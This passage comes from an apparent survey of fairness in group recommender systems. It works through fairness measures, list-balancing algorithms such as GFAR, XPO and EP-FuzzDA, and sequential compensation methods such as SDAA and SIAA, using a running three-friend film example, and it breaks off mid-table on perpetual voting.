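The best order depends on how the members' scores are summarised. The mean is highest when i4 is first, while the minimum is highest when i4 is second. u3 likes only one film, so u3's score depends only on where that film is placed. u2 likes three films, so moving any one of them has less effect on u2's score. Averaging nDCG can therefore favour a member who likes very few films.

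This version of nDCG counts each item as either liked or not liked, so replacing i2 with i3 in any of these orders would not change the scores. Average's list scores 1 for u1, 1 for u2 and 0 for u3, which gives a mean of 0.67 and a minimum of 0.

The choice of summary also affects which method looks better in larger tests. For random groups of eight film viewers, Kaya and colleagues found that Average had a higher mean discounted first hit than turn-taking (0.39 versus 0.36) but a lower average minimum (0.014 versus 0.029). Both minimums are low because most groups had a member with no relevant film.

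The two order-sensitive measures can also disagree. In groups with similar tastes, turn-taking had a higher mean nDCG, which counts all the relevant films, than Average did (0.167 against 0.152). Its mean discounted first hit, which counts only the first relevant film, was slightly lower than Average's (0.476 against 0.485).

Neither measure suits every kind of list. If friends are choosing one film from a ranked list, they are more likely to notice the films near the top. On a playlist, position only determines when a song plays, and someone who hears all twenty songs may not mind whether their favourite comes third or tenth.

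### What each measure requires

Rampisela (2025) warns in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that researchers often adopt fairness measures without checking which results produce the best and worst scores, or whether the measures can always be calculated. For example, Jain's index is undefined when every member has a utility of 0, and nDCG is undefined for a member with no liked items in the test data.

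In the table, "worse off" means that every member's mean relevance falls.

| Measure | What it needs | Uses members in the middle? | Depends on order? | Can it reward making everyone worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max gap or ratio | each member's utility | no | no | yes |
| Minimum utility | each member's utility | no | no | no |
| Variance or average pairwise disagreement | each member's utility | yes | no | yes |
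| Jain's index | each member's utility, on a scale with a true zero | yes | no | yes |
| m-proportionality | each member's ranking of all items, Δ and m | yes, as a yes or no | no | only if someone gains a liked item |
| Zero-recall | the items each member likes | yes, as a yes or no | no | only if someone gains a liked item |
| m-envy-freeness | comparable scores from all members, Δ and m | yes, as a yes or no | no | yes |
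| Mean nDCG or first hit | the items each member likes, and their positions | yes | yes | only if a liked item is added or moves up |
| Minimum nDCG or first hit | the items each member likes, and their positions | no | yes | only if a liked item is added or moves up |
| Min-max ratio of nDCG or first hit | the items each member likes, and their positions | no | yes | yes |

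## Algorithms that balance a single list

A fairness measure can only evaluate a finished list. The algorithms that build the list start from the members' predicted scores, or from the rankings those scores imply, and differ mainly in how they define a balanced list.

### Adding fairness to the mean

*Fairness-Aware Group Recommendation with Pareto-Efficiency*, the 2017 paper by Xiao and colleagues, keeps mean utility as a goal and adds fairness as another. The system looks for the list that maximises

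w × mean utility + (1 − w) × fairness,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Fairness can be the minimum utility, the min-max ratio, Jain's index, or a term that falls as the variance rises.

In the worked example, with minimum utility as the fairness term, the best list depends on the weight w. Above about 0.92, it is i1, i2, i3, the same list that Average produces. Between 0.75 and 0.92 it is i1, i2, i4, and below 0.75 it is i1, i3, i4. The formula does not determine which weight is right.

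Even equal weights can favor one term over the other, depending on the scale of the scores. Suppose the fairness term is 1 minus the variance and w is 0.5. On the original scale from 0 to 5, the best list is i1, i3, i4. Dividing every score by 5 shrinks the mean 5-fold but the variance 25-fold, so fairness counts for less and the best list becomes i1, i2, i4.

### Why the best list is hard to find

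Average can sort the films and take the top N, because a film adds the same amount to the mean whatever else is on the list. With a fairness term, a film's value depends on the other films on the list. For example, i4 is worth much more to the group once the list includes i1, which satisfies u1 and u2.

Xiao and colleagues show that finding the best list is NP-hard under several definitions of utility. To see why, suppose each person either likes a film (a score of 1) or does not (0). The highest possible minimum utility is above zero if and only if some list of N films gives everybody at least one film they like. Deciding whether such a list exists is the set cover problem. A fast method for maximising minimum utility would therefore also solve set cover, for which no fast method is known.

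One way around this is a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the item that most improves the objective and keeps every item it adds. With w at 0.8, it starts with i1. Adding i4 would then raise the lowest total from 2.5 to 6.5, while i2 would raise it only to 5, so the algorithm adds i4 second and i2 third. Kaya and colleagues report the same list for GreedyLM, their version of this method.

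A greedy algorithm can miss a better list. Suppose it must choose two films for two people. Film A scores 5 for the first person and 0 for the second, film B scores 0 and 5, and film C scores 1 for both. If w is 0.3, the algorithm picks C first, because A and B each leave one person with nothing. It then adds A or B, so one person's total is 6 and the other's is 1. Choosing A and B would have given each person a total of 5.

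Integer programming avoids such mistakes. Each film gets a variable that is 1 if the film is on the list and 0 if not, and these variables must sum to N. Another variable, t, stands for the minimum utility, and constraints require every member's utility to be at least t. A solver then maximises w × mean utility + (1 − w) × t. It can rule out large batches of lists when none of them could beat the best list found so far. The solution is exact, but the running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

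Xiao and colleagues report that considering fairness can also make recommendations more accurate. A later test by Kaya and colleagues modestly supports this. For random groups of eight film viewers, GreedyLM recommended on average 12.2 per cent of the test films a member liked, against 11.9 per cent for Average. A version that used variance instead of minimum utility always did worse than GreedyLM.

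### Pareto efficiency

Any fixed weight hides the trade-off between goals, so Xiao and colleagues also apply Pareto efficiency to the goals instead of the members. A list is efficient if no other list does better on one goal without doing worse on another. When the goals are mean utility and minimum utility, the efficient lists are the same three as for the members: i1, i2, i3; i1, i2, i4; and i1, i3, i4.

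A list can be efficient with respect to a set of goals even when another list would make every member of the group better off. If the goals are a high mean and a small min-max gap, the list i2, i4, i5 is efficient because no list has a smaller gap and every list with a higher mean has a larger one. Yet all three friends would be better off with i1, i3, i4.

Sacharidis applies the idea to single items instead of lists. One item dominates another if every member ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. In the example, i1 dominates i2 because u1 and u2 prefer i1 and u3 is indifferent. i1 also dominates i5. No item dominates i1, i3 or i4.

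Sacharidis's method, XPO, takes each member's ranking as input and works in three steps:

1. Count how many items dominate each candidate.
2. Keep the items with the fewest dominators, relaxing the limit only until at least N items remain.
3. Draw many random sets of weights for the members, rank the items by their weighted ranks each time, and recommend the N items that reach the top N most often.

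When N is 3, only i1, i3 and i4 remain after the second step, and Kaya and colleagues report the order i1, i4, i3. A variant called NPO keeps every item dominated by fewer than N others, so it would also consider i2 here.

The filter becomes less effective as groups grow. Two members with unrelated tastes have a one in two chance of agreeing on which of two films is better. For eight such members, the chance that all agree is 1 in 128, so few films dominate others and the random weights largely determine which are chosen. Those weights treat members equally on average, but the method does not track which members already have a film they like in the list. If seven of eight friends share the same tastes, most weightings will favour films for the seven.

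XPO still did well in Sacharidis's test, which used 100 groups of five random MovieLens users and recommended 20 films from 200 candidates. One measure was the share of the list that also appeared in a member's own top 20. For the worst-served member, this share had a mean of 27 per cent under Average and 38 per cent under XPO. The mean over all members was also higher under XPO, at 49 per cent compared with 40 per cent. In groups with similar tastes, the worst-served member's share was 37 per cent under Average and 51 per cent under XPO.

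Average could score worse on both measures because it maximises the mean score rather than overlap with members' own lists. The test also treated the predicted rankings as correct, which favours a method built on rankings. Sacharidis was surprised to find that Average and the Multiplicative strategy were fairer than other researchers' published fairness-aware methods.

### Giving as many members as possible something they like

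The greedy algorithm in Serbos, usually called SPGreedy, directly targets 1-proportionality, the share of members with at least one item they like. It takes as input the items in each member's top Δ per cent. At each step it adds the item that satisfies the largest number of members who are not yet satisfied.

Suppose six friends choose two films. Film A satisfies friends 1, 2 and 3, film B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and film C satisfies 1, 2, 4 and 5. SPGreedy picks C first because it satisfies four people. Adding either A or B then satisfies one more, for a total of five, although A and B together would have satisfied all six.

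The greedy method always satisfies at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) as many members as the best possible package would. If the package must contain a set number of items from each category, such as one restaurant and one bar, Serbos gives a greedy method that satisfies at least half as many members as the best such package. The 63 per cent guarantee does not hold when a member needs two or more liked items to be satisfied.

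SPGreedy's weakness is that it cannot distinguish between films once everyone counts as satisfied. Kaya and colleagues report that it returned i1, i2, i3 for the three friends, the same list as Average's. A loose cutoff can produce this result. If each friend counts as liking their top three films, and u3's tie for third place goes to i1, then i1 alone satisfies the whole group.

### Listing every fair package

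Sato points out that Serbos's problem is hard only when the group is large. Sato's algorithm goes through the films one at a time and records, for each package size, which subsets of the group a package could satisfy. A group of eight has only 256 subsets, so choosing a package of four from 3,706 films takes on the order of 11 million steps, while there are nearly 8 trillion possible packages. The time roughly doubles with each additional member, so the method suits small groups, such as families and friends, better than large ones.

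Because the search is exact, Sato can list all the packages that satisfy a chosen number of members. If a group dislikes the best package for reasons the system has no data on, members can look for another in the list. The full list is far too long to read, so Sato stores it in a compressed form that the system can filter. The group can require a particular film, exclude one, or ask for the fair packages with the highest total score.

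Many packages can meet this definition of fairness. In the smallest MovieLens dataset, which has 1,682 films, more than 100 million packages of four gave each of the eight members of a group at least one film from their top 5 per cent. SPGreedy returns one of these packages more or less arbitrarily.

Sato also searched for the package with the highest sum of proportionality, envy-freeness and total score, each scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for ten random groups of eight users, each group choosing four films.

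| Method | Proportionality | Envy-freeness | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.000 | 0.725 | 0.911 |
| SPGreedy | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.851 |
| Sato's search | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.888 |

Average already satisfied everyone by the proportionality measure, although this is easy to do because the top 5 per cent of 3,706 films is 185 films. Sato's package therefore improved on Average only in envy-freeness, which can rise when a film that everyone dislikes joins the list. The comparison with SPGreedy is more useful, because both methods satisfied every member but Sato's exact search did so with films that the group liked more.

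### GFAR: the chance of finding something good

SPGreedy treats a member as either satisfied or not. Kaya and colleagues instead use the probability that a member is satisfied in their method, GFAR (Group Fairness-Aware Recommendation). They adapted the idea from search engines, where a good results page for "apple" covers both the fruit and the company because the searcher may mean either. GFAR is designed to cover the members of a group in the same way.

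The input is each member's own top-N list. Items earn points as in a Borda count, so the points for a list of three are 2, 1 and 0. Dividing by the total gives p(u, i), the estimated probability that item i is relevant to member u:

p(u, i) = points for i in u's list ÷ total points in u's list.

For u1 and u2, the value is 2/3 for i1 and 1/3 for i2. For u3, it is 2/3 for i4 and 1/3 for i3. All other values are 0.

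GFAR treats the items as independent. The probability that member u finds nothing relevant in a list S is then the product of 1 − p(u, i) over its items, so the probability of finding at least one relevant item is

1 − product of (1 − p(u, i)) over the items i in S.

Adding this up over the members gives f(S), the expected number of members who find something.

The next step is to work out how much a new item adds. Adding item i multiplies u's chance of having found nothing by 1 − p(u, i). That chance therefore falls by p(u, i) times its previous value, and the chance of having found something rises by the same amount. The marginal gain of item i is the sum of these increases:

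gain of i = sum over members u of [p(u, i) × product of (1 − p(u, j)) over the items j already in S].

So each member's interest in the new item counts in proportion to the chance that they have found nothing so far. GFAR starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain. The table shows the gains for the three friends.

| Place | i1 | i2 | i3 | i4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
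| First | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | i1 |
| Second | on the list | 2/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | i4 |
| Third | on the list | 2/9 | 1/9 | on the list | i2 |

After i1, u1 and u2 each have only a one-third chance of having found nothing, so the gain of i2 drops from 2/3 to 2/9. u3 has found nothing yet, and i4 keeps its full gain. The result is i1, i4, i2, the same three films as under turn-taking, but with u3's film in second place instead of third. (Kaya and colleagues print 2/27 and 1/27 for the last two gains, an arithmetical slip that does not affect the choice.)

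Kaya and colleagues define the fairness of an ordered list as the sum of the gains at each place, and call this definition rank-sensitive. But the sum is the same for every order, because each gain is the increase in f when an item is added, and the gains add up to f for the whole list. For i1, i4, i2 the sum is 4/3 + 2/3 + 2/9, and for i1, i2, i4 it is 4/3 + 2/9 + 2/3. The greedy procedure, not the definition, puts u3's film earlier, because it takes the largest gain first.

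GFAR is a softer version of SPGreedy. If p were 1 for every item a member likes and 0 for the rest, f would count satisfied members and the two methods would choose the same items. GFAR still distinguishes between films after the list includes one that each member likes.

However, the probabilities are unrealistic. They sum to 1 for every member, whether that person would enjoy all the films or none. In a list of 20, even a member's favourite gets a probability of only 0.1. GFAR also ignores dislikes. It treats u2's score of 1.5 for i4 the same as a score just outside u2's top three.

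### The 2020 comparison

Kaya and colleagues compared GFAR with Average, turn-taking, GreedyLM, XPO and SPGreedy on MovieLens 1M and on a set of about 750,000 song downloads. They built random, similar and divergent artificial groups of two to eight people, with 1,000 groups for each combination of dataset, size and type. The 42 combinations and ten metrics gave 420 cases.

GFAR was significantly better than every other method in 179 of the 420 cases (43 per cent). It had the best value in another 122, but its lead was not significant. Another method had a better value than GFAR in 76 cases, though not significantly better. In the remaining 43 cases (about 10 per cent), at least one method was significantly better than GFAR.

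The table gives results for random groups of eight. Zero-recall is the share of members with no liked test item among the 20 recommended, so lower is better. Mean nDCG is higher when liked items appear near the top of the list.

| Method | Films: zero-recall | Films: mean nDCG | Songs: zero-recall | Songs: mean nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.279 | 0.127 | 0.253 | 0.092 |
| GreedyLM | 0.253 | 0.127 | 0.205 | 0.093 |
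| SPGreedy | 0.237 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.101 |
| Turn-taking | 0.227 | 0.117 | 0.084 | 0.102 |
| XPO | 0.227 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| GFAR | 0.216 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.113 |

On films, Average left about 2.2 of the eight members without anything they were known to like, and GFAR left 1.7. On songs, the drop was much larger, from 2.0 members to 0.6. But turn-taking, which is far simpler, achieved most of this reduction on both datasets, and on songs it had a significantly better min-max ratio of nDCG than GFAR.

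The count of 179 wins somewhat overstates the evidence. Nine of the ten metrics are the mean, the minimum and the min-max ratio of the same three quantities, so a method that wins on one will often win on others. With so many groups, even small differences can be statistically significant. The divergent groups were hardly more varied in taste than the random ones, so the test provides little evidence about groups with sharply opposed tastes.

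GFAR was the strongest of these six methods in 2020. *Coupled or Decoupled Evaluation for Group Recommendation Methods?* (Peska and Malecek, 2021) repeated much of the set-up with two newer methods. GFAR and XPO were again among the best when judged against members' real ratings, but the ranking changed when the researchers treated the predicted scores as the truth.

### Sharing out relevance like parliamentary seats

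EP-FuzzDA, one of the newer methods, is based on the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to turn votes into parliamentary seats. Each seat goes to the party with the highest value of votes ÷ (seats already won + 1). If party A has 100 votes and party B has 40, A wins the first seat with a value of 100 and the second with 50. A's value then falls to about 33, so B wins the third seat with 40.

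*Fuzzy D'Hondt's Algorithm for On-line Recommendations Aggregation* (Peška and Balkar, 2019) lets a candidate belong partly to several parties, whereas a parliamentary candidate belongs to only one. Peška and Balkar treated recommendation algorithms as the parties in order to merge their lists. Malecek and Peska instead treated the group members as the parties, so partial membership can represent how much each person likes the same film.

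They regard a list as fair if everyone receives about the same total relevance, not only at the end but after every item. The input is each member's scores, plus a weight for each member, normally equal. For each candidate film, EP-FuzzDA works as follows:

1. Add the film's scores from all members to the total relevance of the list so far.
2. Multiply this total by each member's weight to get that member's fair share, and subtract what the member has already received.
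3. Count the film's relevance to each member only up to the amount that member is still owed.
4. Add up the counted relevance, and choose the film with the highest sum.

The three friends again get i1 first, which gives u1 and u2 5 points each and u3 2.5. If i4 came next, the total would be 23 and each fair share would be 7.67. That would leave u1 and u2 owed 2.67 each and u3 owed 5.17. The system would therefore count only 2.67 of u1's 4 points, but all of u2's 1.5 and all of u3's 5, for a sum of 9.17. The sums for i3 and i2 are 8.67 and 8.5, so the system picks i4. The third film is i2, and the list is the same as GFAR's.

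The cap in the third step keeps a well-served member's high scores from determining the next choice. It also makes the method depend on scores being comparable between people. A harsh rater always appears underserved, and a member who likes very few films can never receive an equal total. GFAR avoids this problem by using only rankings.

Peska and Malecek ran a test that treated predicted scores as the truth. For groups of eight similar film viewers, EP-FuzzDA had an average min-max ratio of 0.73, compared with 0.46 for Average and 0.43 for FuzzDA, an earlier version without the cap. On songs, the ratios were 0.82 for EP-FuzzDA, 0.60 for FuzzDA and 0.47 for Average.

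### A Choquet-Borda method from 2026

*Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback* (March 2026) predicts missing ratings with a new measure of how similar two users are. It then pools each member's 40 best films and adds the 50 with the highest Borda counts. It combines the members' ratings for these candidates with a formula called the Choquet integral and recommends the films with the highest results.

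The Choquet integral starts from the lowest rating and moves up to the next one, and so on. It multiplies each increase by a weight for the set of members who rate the film at least that high. The ratings for i4 are 1.5, 4 and 5, so its group score is

1.5 + 2.5 × (weight of u1 and u3 together) + 1 × (weight of u3 alone).

If each set's weight is its share of the group, the score is 1.5 + 1.67 + 0.33 = 3.5, the same as under Average. If every set smaller than the whole group has a weight of 0, the score is 1.5, as under Least Misery. If every set has a weight of 1, the score is 5, as under Most Pleasure. The integral can therefore express many compromises between these strategies.

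The paper's weights depend partly on how many films a member has rated, so frequent raters tend to have more influence, which is hard to justify as fair. The method also scores each film separately, so it does not compensate a member who dislikes the films already on the list.

The researchers tested it on 120 random groups of three to 30 people, against an earlier method with the same Choquet step. For lists of 40 MovieLens films, mean satisfaction was 4.74 out of 5, up from 4.68 with the earlier method, and fairness (1 minus the variance) was 0.979, up from 0.972. For lists of five, both methods had the same fairness and a mean satisfaction that rounded to 5.00.

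Results on FilmTrust, a smaller film dataset, help separate the effects of the components. With lists of five, adding the Borda candidates to the earlier method raised satisfaction from 4.46 to 4.48 but lowered 1 minus the variance from 0.942 to 0.936. Changing the similarity measure as well raised the figures to 4.53 and 0.952. But with a different way of choosing similar users, the new similarity measure lowered satisfaction from 4.44 to 4.32.

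These comparisons are weak evidence of fairer lists. The researchers calculate satisfaction mostly from predicted ratings, so a system that predicts higher ratings can appear to satisfy groups better. The reported fairness figures are also inconsistent, since a mean of 4.53 and a variance of about 0.05 imply a Jain's index of about 0.998, but the paper gives 0.974. The paper does not compare the method with GFAR, XPO or EP-FuzzDA.

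### What fairness costs in mean utility

If the predicted scores are correct, no list has a higher mean utility than Average's, so a fairer method can at best match it. For similar groups of eight, Peska and Malecek found that EP-FuzzDA's mean was 4 per cent lower than Average's on films and 5 per cent lower on songs, but the utility of the worst-served member was 26 per cent higher on films and 34 per cent higher on songs. In Sato's test, the package that did best on all three goals had a total score 2.5 per cent below Average's.

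Making recommendations fairer need not lower members' mean satisfaction when the test uses ratings hidden from the system. In Kaya and colleagues' random groups of eight, GFAR's mean nDCG was 8 per cent higher than Average's on films and 23 per cent higher on songs. In groups with similar tastes, the gain on films was 25 per cent. Average maximises the mean of the predictions, but this does not guarantee a list with the most items that members turn out to like.

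Not every fair method has this benefit. Turn-taking lowered mean nDCG by about 7 per cent on films in the random groups, but raised it by 11 per cent on songs. XPO matched Average on mean nDCG for films, but members had to look slightly further down the list to find the first film they liked.

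## Making up for a loss in later rounds

A balanced list is little help to u3 if the friends watch only one film from it, but if they meet every week, they can make up for u3's loss next time. In *Fair Sequential Group Recommendations in SQUIRREL Movies*, Chrysostomaki, Stratigi and colleagues (2023) describe the aim as leaving every member fairly satisfied after several rounds, even if some are not very satisfied in a given round.

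Making up for a member's loss in later rounds is easiest to defend when choices are low-stakes and frequent. Felfernig and colleagues point out that groups often choose restaurants and films repeatedly. People buying a flat together may never have a later round in which to make up for a loss.

Average doesn't take earlier rounds into account. Suppose the friends watch one film a week, chosen from five new films with the same scores as i1 to i5. Average picks the film with i1's scores every week, so u3 always gets a film they would rate 2.5.

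Stratigi, Nummenmaa and colleagues show the same pattern with real ratings in *Fair Sequential Group Recommendations*. They followed one artificial group of five people through five rounds of ten films each. Under the Average method, the same person was the least satisfied in every round. Least Misery did no better, with that person's satisfaction at 0 in every round.

### Satisfaction and the gap over several rounds

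Stratigi and colleagues start from normalised satisfaction, which compares the group's list with the member's own best list, and average it over the rounds:

overall satisfaction = sum of the member's normalised satisfaction in each round ÷ number of rounds.

The gap over all rounds is the highest overall satisfaction minus the lowest. This can differ from the average of the gaps in the separate rounds. Suppose one friend has a satisfaction of 1 and another 0.6, and the next week they swap. The gap is 0.4 in both weeks, but each friend has an overall satisfaction of 0.8, so the gap over the two rounds is 0. If the same friend had been the more satisfied one both times, with the same scores, the gap over the two rounds would be 0.4. Rampisela notes that researchers have measured fairness both round by round and over all rounds together.

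The gap in users' average satisfaction over all rounds is never larger than the average of the gaps in each round. It is smaller when different people lose in different rounds, which is what compensation is meant to achieve. But averaging treats a very good round and a very bad one as equivalent to two average rounds, whereas in Masthoff and Gatt's model of mood, a bad film also reduces enjoyment of the next one.

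### Giving more weight to members who lost

The simplest way to compensate people is to give their preferences more weight next time. Felfernig and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind by Stettinger and colleagues, for groups whose members say how much they care about criteria such as price. The system first calculates the share of past decisions that supported each member's preferences, then adjusts the weights that member gave:

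new weight = old weight × (1 + group's average share − member's share).

Suppose eight past decisions supported one member four times, another six times and a third all eight times. Their shares are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.75. The first member's weights rise by 25 per cent, the second's stay the same and the third's fall by 25 per cent. The scheme counts only wins and losses, so it treats a member who narrowly misses out the same as one who gets something they hate.

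Felfernig and colleagues also describe a method by Quijano-Sanchez and colleagues that takes personality into account. If the last choice disadvantaged someone with a strong personality, the system compensates them immediately. This may prevent arguments, but it risks making quieter members wait longer. In the travel experiment by Delic and colleagues, members likely to avoid conflict were more often dissatisfied after losing.

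### SDAA: listening to whoever came last

SDAA (Sequential Dynamic Adaptation Aggregation), the first of three methods by Stratigi and colleagues, mixes an item's mean score with the score given by the member who was least satisfied in the previous round:

group score = (1 − α) × mean score + α × least satisfied member's score.

The weight α is the previous round's gap in normalised satisfaction. In the first round, or when everyone was equally satisfied in the previous one, α is 0 and SDAA gives the same result as Average. The wider the gap, the more that round's least satisfied member determines the next choice.

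The table follows the three friends for three weeks, with one film a week and the same scores each time.

| Week | α | Film like | u1 | u2 | u3 | Gap that week | Gap over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | i1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | i4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | i1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

In week 2, the system compensates u3. The film like i4 scores 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.25 and the film like i1 scores 3.33, so the system picks the film like i4. Because u2 would rate that film 1.5, the system favours u2 in week 3 and returns to a film like i1.

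The two kinds of film then alternate for as long as the scores stay the same. After any even number of weeks, overall satisfaction is 0.90 for u1, 0.65 for u2 and 0.75 for u3. Under Average, these values would be 1, 1 and 0.50. SDAA raises the minimum from 0.50 to 0.65 but lowers the mean from 0.83 to 0.77, and u2 replaces u3 as the least satisfied member.

Taking turns can be better than compromising. If every week the friends watched a film like i3, which none of them would rate below 3, the gap would be 0.20, slightly smaller than under SDAA. But the minimum would be 0.60 and the mean 0.73, both lower than under SDAA.

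### SIAA: a separate weight for each member

SIAA (Sequential Individual Adaptation Aggregation) gives every member a weight, multiplies their scores by it and adds up the results. The weight is

(1 − b) × (1 − overall satisfaction so far) + b × shortfall in the last round,

where the shortfall is how far the member's satisfaction was below that of the best-served member. The constant b determines how much the last round counts compared with the whole history. Stratigi and colleagues chose its value by experiment.

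With b at 0.5, SIAA picks the same films for the three friends as SDAA. After week 1, u1 and u2 are fully satisfied and have a weight of 0, so u3 alone chooses the second film. This is harsh on u1 and u2, who in effect lose their vote because they were lucky the week before.

Stratigi and colleagues included the last round because a long history makes a system slow to react. With b at 0, the weights for the friends' fourth film are 0.07 for u1, 0.23 for u2 and 0.33 for u3, who by then has the lowest overall satisfaction, 0.67. The film like i1 still narrowly beats the one like i4, by 2.33 to 2.28, so u3 loses twice in a row. With b at 0.5, u3's loss in week 3 counts for more, and the film like i4 wins by 2.39 to 1.79.

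### Average+: a more balanced list each time

Average+ first takes the items with the highest mean scores, five times as many as the final list needs. It puts the top one on the list, then repeatedly adds whichever of the others produces the smallest gap in satisfaction.

To build a list of three films from i1 to i5, Average+ picks i1, then i3, then i4. The gap is 0.22, slightly smaller than the 0.24 for Average's list. The list i1, i2, i4 would have had a gap of 0.19, but Average+ doesn't find it because i3 looked better as the second film.

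Unlike the other two methods, Average+ does not account for who lost before. It is designed to make each round fair in itself. If each round has only one item, it therefore always gives the same result as Average, and u3 would lose every week.

### The same member can keep losing

Stratigi and colleagues claim that under SDAA, a member who is less satisfied than everyone else in one round will be more satisfied than at least one other member in the next. Their proof assumes that SDAA must favour a member who came last. But the strength of this preference depends on the size of the gap, so a member who came last by a small margin gets almost no help.

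A small example shows that the claim is false. Suppose two friends watch one film a round, chosen from two new ones. In each round, the first friend would score the films 5 and 4.4, and the second would score them 4 and 4.2. The first film has the higher mean score, 4.5 against 4.3, so it is chosen in the first round. The first friend's satisfaction is then 5 ÷ 5, or 1, and the second friend's is 4 ÷ 4.2, or about 0.95.

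In the next round α is therefore only 0.05, and the first kind of film wins again, by 4.48 to 4.30. The gap is the same as before, so every later round has the same result. The result would change only if α were above 0.5.

The second friend loses little in this case, but the loss can be much larger. Suppose one kind of film scores 5 for the first friend and 3 for the second, while another kind scores 0 and 5. The first kind wins the opening round and leaves the second friend with a satisfaction of 0.6. With α at 0.4, it wins the next round too, by 3.6 to 3.5. This pattern continues indefinitely, with the first friend getting their best available film every week and the second getting one that scores 60 per cent as much as their best. Repeated losses never add up because SDAA takes only the previous round into account.

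SIAA avoids the problem in both examples. The first friend is fully satisfied after the opening round and has a weight of 0, so the second friend chooses next.

### Fifteen rounds of films and books

Stratigi and colleagues tested their methods on artificial groups drawn from 20 million MovieLens ratings and 15 million GoodReads book reviews. They built 100 groups of five for each of three patterns: four similar members and one outlier, a subgroup of three and another of two, and five people with dissimilar tastes. Each group received ten new items a round for 15 rounds. Between rounds, the researchers added newer ratings to the system, so the predictions changed.

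Separate plots show mean satisfaction and the gap between the least and most satisfied members. A table gives the F-score, which combines the two, after 15 rounds for groups whose members stayed the same.

| Groups | Average | SDAA | SIAA | Average+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, one outlier | 0.594 | 0.650 | 0.643 | 0.640 |
| Films, two camps | 0.592 | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.637 |
| Films, all dissimilar | 0.591 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.636 |
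| Books, one outlier | 0.510 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.562 |
| Books, two camps | 0.444 | 0.486 | 0.493 | 0.502 |
| Books, all dissimilar | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.595 |

All three new methods beat Average in every row, by 0.04 to 0.06. If Average and SDAA both had a mean satisfaction of 0.7 in the first row, their F-scores would correspond to gaps of 0.48 and 0.39, so the outlier would be far behind even with SDAA.

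The methods reached similar F-scores in different ways. SIAA had about the same high mean satisfaction as Average but a smaller gap. Average+ reduced the gap but also lowered satisfaction somewhat. SDAA had a smaller gap than Average+ on films but a larger one on books, where ratings were sparser and predictions probably less reliable.

The results for Average+ raise doubts about how much the other methods gained from memory. Average+ keeps no record of who lost in earlier rounds, yet it had the best F-score on books and came within 0.011 of the best on films. With ten items, a single round can usually include something for everyone. The experiment did not test rounds of one item, where only a method with memory could have improved on Average.

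Results in the earlier paper by Stratigi and colleagues also suggest that adjusting α in every round matters less than giving the least satisfied member some weight. After 15 rounds in groups with one outlier, the F-score was 0.672 for Average, 0.713 with α fixed at 0.4 and 0.725 for SDAA. In the other types of group, SDAA's lead over the fixed weight was less than 0.01. However, Stratigi and colleagues had picked 0.4 after extensive trials, whereas SDAA needs no such tuning.

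F-scores fell steadily for every method. For the Average method, in film groups with one outlier, they dropped from 0.855 after one round to 0.594 after 15. Stratigi and colleagues explain that the groups had used up the best items. The drop is probably larger than it would be for real friends, because the system had removed 150 films by the end, while a group that watched one film from each list would have seen 15.

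In the same film groups, Average+ had the highest discounted first hit (0.933, against 0.894 for Average and 0.861 for SDAA), so members usually found something they liked near the top of the list. But its nDCG, which counts all the favourites on the list, was only 0.034, against 0.042 for Average and 0.044 for SDAA. The two measures probably use different definitions of a favourite, because with ten items a first hit of 0.89 would normally imply an nDCG of at least 0.2.

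Like most tests in this field, the experiment used predicted scores to measure satisfaction. Nobody watched a bad film and then a good one, so the results cannot show whether people feel that the second makes up for the first.

### Learning which strategy to use

SDAA and SIAA adjust for past rounds but don't account for future ones. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximize reward over time, could in principle trade a loss now for a larger gain later. SQUIRREL, a framework by Stratigi, Pitoura and Stefanidis, applies it to repeated group choices. In each round, it uses every member's overall satisfaction to pick one of six methods, including Average, SDAA, SIAA and Average+. The reward is either the group's mean satisfaction or the F-score.

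The designer's choice of reward determines what kind of fairness the program learns. *SQUIRREL 2.0* added rewards based on 2-proportionality, the share of members who like at least two items on the list. Hasan, Pervez and colleagues trained the program on 80 groups of film viewers and tested it on 20, each with one member whose tastes differed from the rest.

Rewarding mean satisfaction alone produced the most satisfied groups and rewarding 2-proportionality alone produced the least satisfied, but both left a relatively large gap between the least and most satisfied members. Combining the two rewards produced the smallest gap, slightly smaller than that of the F-score reward, which includes the gap directly.

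These results are limited evidence for reinforcement learning. Hasan and colleagues say the satisfaction and gap results come from the training groups. They also compare the four rewards only with one another, so the results do not show whether the learned choices beat always using SIAA or always using Average+.

In *Evaluating Diversity in Sequential Group Recommendations*, Zulfiqar, Lenzi and Stefanidis (2025) let SQUIRREL recommend the same item again, since groups may want to return to something they enjoyed. They also rewarded variety and found that it has to be balanced against satisfaction. In *Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning based Group Recommendation System with Multi-head Attention*, Izadkhah and Rekabdar (2024) used reinforcement learning to adapt to group size. Their system takes a weighted average of members' preferences in small groups and uses a neural network to combine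 them in larger ones.

A record of past rounds can also help explain a choice. The web application by Chrysostomaki and colleagues shows a line chart of every member's satisfaction in each round. Seeing that u3 lost the week before might make u2 more willing to accept a film like i4. The chart would also show which members had been getting their way.

### The parallel with perpetual voting

Social choice theorists study a similar problem called perpetual voting, in which the same people vote repeatedly without knowing how many rounds there will be. The result of each round depends on the current votes and the earlier winners. A common aim is proportionality, so that a minority of 40 per cent gets its way in about 40 per cent of rounds.

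Proportionality and a small gap can require very different choices. Suppose four friends love action films and a fifth loves only musicals. Each person's satisfaction is 1 for their favourite kind of film and 0 for the other.

| Schedule | Each of the four | The fifth | Mean | Gap over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
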